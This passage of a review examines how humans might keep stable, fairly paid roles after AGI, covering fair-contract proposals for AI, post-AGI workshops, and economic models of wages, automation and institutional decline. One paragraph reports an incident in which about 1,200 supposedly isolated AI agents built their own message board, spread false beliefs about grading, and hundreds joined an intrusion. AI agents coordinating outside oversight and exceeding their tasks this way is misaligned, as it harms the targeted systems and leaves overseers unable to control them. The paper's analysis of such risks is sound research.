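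Their finding also complicates the earlier work by Vinitsky and others, whose agents learned norms by watching who punished whom. A record of punishments is good evidence of a society's norms only if the punishers are sincere. If companies' agents report their rivals to gain an advantage, a newcomer that learns from the record will learn the wrong norms.

These papers go some way towards filling the gaps in the 2020 proposal.

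| Work | Kind of work | What it adds to the 2020 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Position paper with a prompting experiment | A possible objective, and test cases with the researchers' own answers |
| Stańczak and colleagues | Position paper | An account of why written objectives leave gaps |
| Edelman and colleagues | Position paper that builds on a tested interview method | A way to ask people whether a set of values is fair |
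| Ye and Steinhardt | Method tested in simulations | Enforcement that is harder to exploit |

There is still no test in which an AI system interacts with people who have unstated expectations and those people then judge whether it respected those expectations.

### Unfair terms and lost bargaining power

A machine that learned the customs of a slave-owning society would learn that slavery is acceptable. Edelman and colleagues use abolition to explain what thick models add. A list of preferences shows only that people's tastes changed, whereas a thick model can also represent the more general principles, such as universal dignity, that support the change.

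Levine and colleagues want AI systems to keep each rule connected to the agreement it stands for, so that they can reconsider the rule when the facts change. In their example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A system that takes the ban's purpose into account can allow an exception. This case is easy because nobody loses. Abolition made slave owners worse off, so a test that requires everyone to gain compared with the existing arrangement would have blocked it. Slavery was never a valid contract, because the definition of a contract excludes coercion, but the system then needs some other starting point from which to measure gains.

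In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who also co-wrote the 2025 proposal, suggest a version of the theory that centres on impartial deliberation. One familiar way to deliberate impartially is to choose terms without knowing which position one will occupy, and hardly anyone would accept slavery that way. This removes the bias towards the existing order, but it moves away from learning the terms that people actually live by. A system that corrected every custom it classified as unfair would enforce a theory of justice chosen by its developers.

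A fair contract can also turn into a bad one without anyone breaking it. Suppose a worker and a company can produce 10 together. She could earn 4 elsewhere, and the company could make 2 without her. Nash's bargaining solution gives each side its alternative plus half of the remaining 4, so she gets 6 and the company gets 4. Then machines improve, so that she could earn only 1 elsewhere and the company could make 8 without her. She now gets 1 plus half of the remaining 1, or 1.5. An AI system that calculated the agreement correctly both times would have lowered her share as her bargaining power fell, and approved both results.

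Impartial deliberation would give a worker better terms, since people who didn't know whether they would be workers or shareholders would want some protection for workers. But the company chooses the AI system, and one that applies impartial terms costs it more than one that uses the company's stronger bargaining position. Levine and colleagues propose taking rules from democratic processes, because such rules could bind all companies equally.

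To address the imbalance, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI intermediaries that negotiate for thousands of consumers at once and pay suppliers according to how much they improve those consumers' lives. They also mention higher taxes on economic activity that does nothing for people. Intermediaries could help consumers who are too scattered to bargain with a large AI company, but they would spend their customers' money, and people who had lost their wages would have little of it. Taxes require a government that still answers to its citizens, and Edelman and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* on why it might stop doing so.

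Citizens could also be too slow to respond. In another of their examples, a powerful company's AI system obtains permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can object. They propose AI representatives that can negotiate limits in real time based on what citizens value. Such a representative could object before construction began, but it could stop the project only if the law already gave citizens the power to refuse the permit.

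## Stable roles for humans, 2025 and 2026

Legal powers can be taken away, so Direction 29 had aimed for a more stable role, one in which nobody gains by replacing the human. Two groups worked on related problems in 2025 and 2026. Some *Gradual Disempowerment* researchers held workshops on what a good and stable future might look like, and economists worked out what people would earn once machines could do every job.

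### The post-AGI workshops

David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first workshop, held on 14 July 2025 alongside the machine-learning conference ICML. It was about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. In *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers asked what roles humans could play in such a world and which good equilibria, "if any", would be stable. They also asked whether aligning single AI systems with single people could be enough to solve global coordination problems, a question similar to the one Critch and Christiano argued over in 2021.

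Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, opened with a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?". He imagined "locusts", who want only to turn all resources into copies of themselves as fast as possible, and asked whether anyone with other values could keep up. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, noted two disadvantages that Carlsmith saw in good behaviour. Developers may need extra time or money to make a system safe, and good values may rule out profitable actions. Research can reduce the time and money that safety requires. But a company loses money because of its values if it keeps a person in a job a machine could do better, and no discovery about training will remove that loss. The classic remedies in Carlsmith's talk were for the competitors to agree in advance or for someone to restrict the competition.

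Two speakers disagreed about whether states would go on treating their citizens well. Morgan MacInnes argued that a country's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other countries, so competition can favour institutions that make people worse off. Schaeffer could not decide whether this was a string of platitudes or clearly wrong. Liam Patell replied with a result from evolutionary game theory showing that, with only two states, there is an equilibrium in which citizens keep their welfare. The number of states matters because each has more rivals to fear when there are many.

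In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future that respects human interests after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He had hoped the workshop would make people notice the lack of a plan, but worried that it would instead give the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation.

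The organisers of the second workshop, held in San Diego on 3 December 2025, assumed that people would be able to control or align advanced AI and asked what would happen next. One of their questions in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* was how to keep humans involved "when the machine alternative is more efficient and higher quality". The same question could introduce Critch and Krueger's Direction 29. One organiser thought afterwards that nobody had good answers, though people were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. A participant found little specific discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it was nobody's job to think about them.

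Critch and Krueger, who wrote ARCHES, were both on the programme of the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026. According to its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, Critch was to speak on "Schelling Goodness" and Krueger on how to pause AGI. The organisers wanted to know whether any equilibrium preserves human values that bring no competitive advantage. In the three workshop announcements, the organisers did not mention ARCHES or human-compatible equilibria, or ask for a game or a model of a human player. The workshops restated the problem for a whole society without using the 2020 method, so they reinvented Direction 29, as the paper they grew out of had done. Critch and Krueger may well have brought up their old definition in conversation, but the titles of their talks suggest other subjects.

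### What a person's work is worth

Economists have a precise way to ask when an employer gains by replacing someone, which is to compare the person's pay with the cost of the machine. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, used it to study an economy with AGI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, writes the amount of any kind of work that gets done as

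X = L + Q / α

L is the amount of work people do on the task, Q is the computing power machines spend on it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, that total computing power grows without limit, and that competitive markets pay workers and owners of computers whatever they add to output.

Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay the same size while everything else expands. Food and energy production are probably bottlenecks. The arts, hospitality, judging court cases and academic economics may be supplementary. He proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because the fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. Humans may still do some bottleneck work alongside machines, and may have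 some supplementary work to themselves.

In the long run, nobody can earn more than A × α, because anyone who asked for more would cost more than a machine. Here A is the output from one more unit of computing power, and α is the computing power needed to copy the most computationally demanding task.

An example with invented figures shows the effect on incomes. Suppose there are 100 workers, replacing each for a day takes 20 units of computing power, and each unit produces goods worth 2. Each worker then earns 40 a day.

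| Computing power | Total output per day | Daily pay per person | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 40 | 50% |
| 18,000 | 40,000 | 40 | 10% |
| 198,000 | 400,000 | 40 | 1% |

In the table, nobody's pay falls, but the economy grows fiftyfold and nearly all the gains go to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo likewise expects labour's share of income to approach zero. By his figures, a human brain performs at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, so eight billion people together perform at most roughly 10<sup>28</sup>. Computers could reach 10<sup>54</sup> in the long run, by one estimate.

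He also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and be better off. The argument requires labour and computing power to be the only scarce resources, but the zone would also need farmland, and would have to outbid the machine economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks AGI would also increase the supply of land and energy. The zone's people would also need a state willing to protect their claim to the land, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state that no longer needed its citizens would do so.

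Other models predict worse outcomes for workers. In *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025), AGI at first makes human workers more valuable, then replaces them, and their economic power falls exponentially until wages collapse. Restrepo's model shows that wages don't have to collapse just because workers can be replaced, since a company that uses computing power to copy a worker can't use it for something else.

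At 40 a day, no employer gains by replacing anyone, so every job in the table meets Direction 29's condition, but the jobs meet it because pay has adjusted until they do. Any role will meet the condition if the person accepts little enough, so the condition should also require that the role pay enough to live on. If a worker needs 30 a day, a stable arrangement is possible between 30 and 40. If she needs 50, none is possible unless somebody adds at least 10 a day that only a human can receive. Critch and Krueger's definition sets no minimum for what the human gets, which makes it too weak on the point people would probably care about most.

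Restrepo finds that the effect on wages also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If computing power is plentiful but algorithms still need to improve, each breakthrough automates a task at once. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated.

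### Work that buyers want from a person

Some work might escape the limit because customers insist on a human. Restrepo treats this "human touch" as a reason for α to be high. He doubts that many people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist matched the best in the world, was available at any hour and never tired.

In the small case, if making up for the missing human touch takes 5 more units of computing power a day, the limit on pay rises from 40 to 50 and stays there. In the "Are you human?" game, by contrast, a player who rewards only humans will turn down any machine, however good. In Restrepo's terms, α is then infinite, which his assumptions exclude.

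Pay then depends on how much buyers spend. Suppose everyone always spends 2 per cent of income on services that only humans may provide. With 198,000 units of computing power, the 100 workers would earn the most, about 81 a day each, by providing only these services and leaving all other work to machines. If computing power then grew tenfold, so would their pay, and their share of income would stay at 2 per cent. But if buyers set aside a fixed sum instead, pay would stop rising and the share would again fall towards zero, even though the human check would still secure the jobs. Because owners of computing power would have most of the income, they would also be most of the buyers, so people's livelihoods would depend on the tastes of a group that might be quite small.

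There is some evidence for this preference. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) cites auctions in which people bid less for artwork they believed involved AI. Even slight AI involvement lowered bids a great deal, so bidders seemed to treat human origin as all-or-nothing. The paper distinguishes art from care work and tutoring, and from work that requires someone to accept legal and moral responsibility. It also warns that a premium for human care may not reach the women, migrants and low-paid workers who do most of it today.

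In the game, the check costs nothing and never fails, but sellers in a market have a reason to cheat. If a client pays 81 for a day of human work that a machine can imitate for 40, a seller who secretly uses the machine gains 41. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be at least 410 to remove the temptation. This is why the paper proposes making verification of human origin a kind of public infrastructure. Enforcing the check may be the hardest part, although Critch and Krueger considered the check the trivial case.

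It also matters why customers want a human. They may think people make better products, or they may value human work for itself. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market designed to separate these two reasons. Human producers who work with AI compete against producers that are entirely AI. Together they make more than 1,600 computer games, and the experimenters control what buyers know about who made each one. If human producers keep an advantage when buyers don't know who made the games, it comes from the games' quality, and better AI could erase it. If the advantage appears only when buyers know, it is closer to the "Are you human?" game, and anyone who could lie about a game's origin could take it away. ARCHES had no test in which a human and a possible replacement competed for the same customers.

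Humans may also keep the job of evaluating what AI produces. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) divides an occupation into carrying out tasks and evaluating the results, and notes that people may still have to evaluate work that AI can do. In one of its illustrations, a 10 per cent fall in demand for human execution reduces total human work by 7.5 per cent in one occupation and 5.7 per cent in another, where evaluation makes up more of the job. Licensing and liability rules help determine how much evaluation stays with people, so this protection depends partly on the law requiring human checks.

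Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that such work will never run out. They model AI's reliability as a stock that people build up by auditing, correcting and judging, and that wears away as tasks and standards change. If a stock of 100 loses a tenth each year, someone has to replace 10 every year to maintain it, however advanced the models are. Their calibration suggests that 5 to 7 per cent of labour could go to this work in the long run. The model explains why the maintenance never ends, but not why a person should do it. Ansari and colleagues treat it as human work, while Restrepo assumes that machines will learn to do everything, including evaluation.

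Restrepo's work is parallel to ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment* and cites neither. It belongs to the economics of automation, a field much older than ARCHES. His model deals with the same replacement decision, but without programs that read each other or predictions of how a human will behave. It still gives the clearest answer so far to the question behind Direction 29.

### When machines learn to work together

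In Restrepo's model, workers compete with machines one task at a time. But ARCHES also warned that better coordination among AI systems could displace people even if no single system improved. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents a model in which this happens.

The model separates *competence*, how well an agent does tasks, from *coordination*, how well it works with others. In the main example, a firm with m workers produces, for each worker,

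L × e<sup>φm/(1+m)</sup> × (1 + m)<sup>y−1</sup>

L is the team's competence, y is its average coordination, and φ, set at 7/4, measures the gain from dividing up the work. As a firm grows, the gains from dividing work level off and the difficulty of keeping everyone informed outweighs them. Output per worker peaks at a firm size of φ/(1 − y) − 1, which is 6 workers when coordination is 0.75 and 34 when it is 0.95. When coordination is above 1, a bigger firm always does better.

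The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Weakness in one skill holds back the whole product, so a coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a balanced team has 5. A group of people with different strengths can therefore beat an AI system that is better than the average person. Firms can run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each, and people won't work for less than 0.25.

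| Stage of AI | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Equal to the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at tasks, with no gain in coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

When AI equals the average person, all fourteen people keep their jobs but earn much less. When AI surpasses everyone at tasks, coordinators become the better-paid group, because they make teams of AI copies more productive. If AI improves at coordination instead, some coordinators lose their jobs, while all the coders and writers keep theirs. The coders and writers keep their jobs partly because they cost well under half as much as an AI copy once AI surpasses them at tasks.

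To see what happens when people won't work for so little, Imas and colleagues raise the minimum acceptable pay to 1, the cost of a copy. In one scenario, AI gets better at tasks, and a firm with both humans and machines gradually cuts its specialists from about 4.6 to none. In the other, only AI's coordination improves. All twelve specialists keep working until coordination reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms undercut the human ones and employment drops to zero.

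Because the drop is sudden, tracking employment would not reveal disempowerment before the threshold. The drop also doesn't require machines to have superhuman skill. Human firms disappear because machines have become better at working with one another.

The model also accounts for competitors like those that made Alice lose her blog, which the 2020 definition left out because it covered only one human and one machine. Imas and colleagues treat an industry as in equilibrium only if no new firm, even one with no people, could enter at a profit. If humans have a role in that equilibrium, no rival can profit by doing without them. But competition in the model selects whichever arrangement creates the most total value, whether or not it includes humans. Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

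It is uncertain whether real AI systems are near the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of language models failed at 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over. They also treat the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as a failure of coordination. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up their own message board and came to share false beliefs about how they would be graded, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. The incident could also be read as a success of coordination, because several hundred agents acted together, as a company without people would need them to, even though they did not do their assigned tasks.

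Their account of firms comes from Ronald Coase, who asked why one giant company doesn't employ everyone, and from later theories of management. It too parallels Direction 29, and is relevant to cooperation as well as replacement.

### A model of institutions that stop deciding

Much of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns politics, which market models leave out. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) tries to model it. In its account, AI systems that select for attention make dramatic crises look more urgent than slow dangers. Governments therefore direct their money and experts to emergencies, hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation seems slow, and gradually lose the people who could have questioned those decisions. By then, citizens still vote but have little influence on what is decided. The AI systems may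 be following values that society has outgrown, and nobody has the skill to change them.

Sahoo expresses the central step as an equation for an institution's capacity C to question and change what AI recommends:

C<sub>t+1</sub> = C<sub>t</sub> × (1 − δD<sub>t</sub> − α)

D is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI, and δ is 0.08. α is a separate loss of 0.09, which applies only in years when the institution doesn't use its capacity. Delegation rises as capacity falls and as the pull of attention-grabbing crises grows. An institution that delegated everything would lose 17 per cent of its capacity a year.

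Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after about 18 years, and that giving people formal ways to contest decisions delays this to about 25. These dates depend on the level of capacity at which the loss becomes irreversible, which the paper never gives. Under full delegation, capacity falls below half in the fourth year, below a tenth in the thirteenth, and to about 3.5 per cent after 18 years. The paper also does not specify the function that links delegation to crises and capacity, so nobody else could reproduce the simulation from the paper alone.

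The equation also has no term for recovery, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. This conflicts with Sahoo's claim that institutions which start out strong can keep delegation in check and stay strong. An institution that used its judgement every year and delegated a steady tenth of its decisions would still lose half its capacity in about 86 years, and eventually all of it. By leaving out things like the training of new staff, Sahoo is assuming the decline that the model is meant to explain.

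Sahoo cites the US federal budget as evidence, claiming that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper gives these sums as about 86 and 52 per cent of all federal spending, which would make the entire budget less than $180 billion, but the government spends trillions. Even correct figures would show only that budgets had shifted, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. The paper is best read as a causal argument accompanied by equations, and the argument is reasonable enough to deserve a better test.

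*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects more broadly that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Wars, shortages or a political revolt could interrupt that progress long before people lost all influence. Restrepo's limitless computing power and Sahoo's smooth decline both depend on a similar assumption, and Sahoo admits that equations like these can't capture sudden changes of regime.

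Sahoo's remedies come closer to Direction 29 than the model does. They include protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that humans must deliberate on the most important decisions. The rule is there because people will lose the ability to decide if they stop using it, not because they decide better than machines. This amounts to an "Are you human?" check with a public purpose, and it gives taxpayers a reason to fund the role even when a machine would do the job more cheaply. Sahoo builds on later work, citing *Gradual Disempowerment* and Critch and Russell's taxonomy but not ARCHES.

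The paper also suggests measures such as how much longer officials take than AI to reach a decision, how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention, and how often people challenge an AI system's recommendations. The last is ambiguous, because challenges would also become rarer if the recommendations improved. All three concern an institution's ability to decide for itself, and give little indication of whether anyone would gain by replacing its staff.

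Douglas and Duvenaud took part in a 2026 study, led by Mrinank Sharma, that measured disempowerment in individuals' everyday use of language models. This is a separate question from whether people lose their jobs to AI, because a person can come to rely on a chatbot for every decision and keep her job, or lose it to a machine she has never spoken to.
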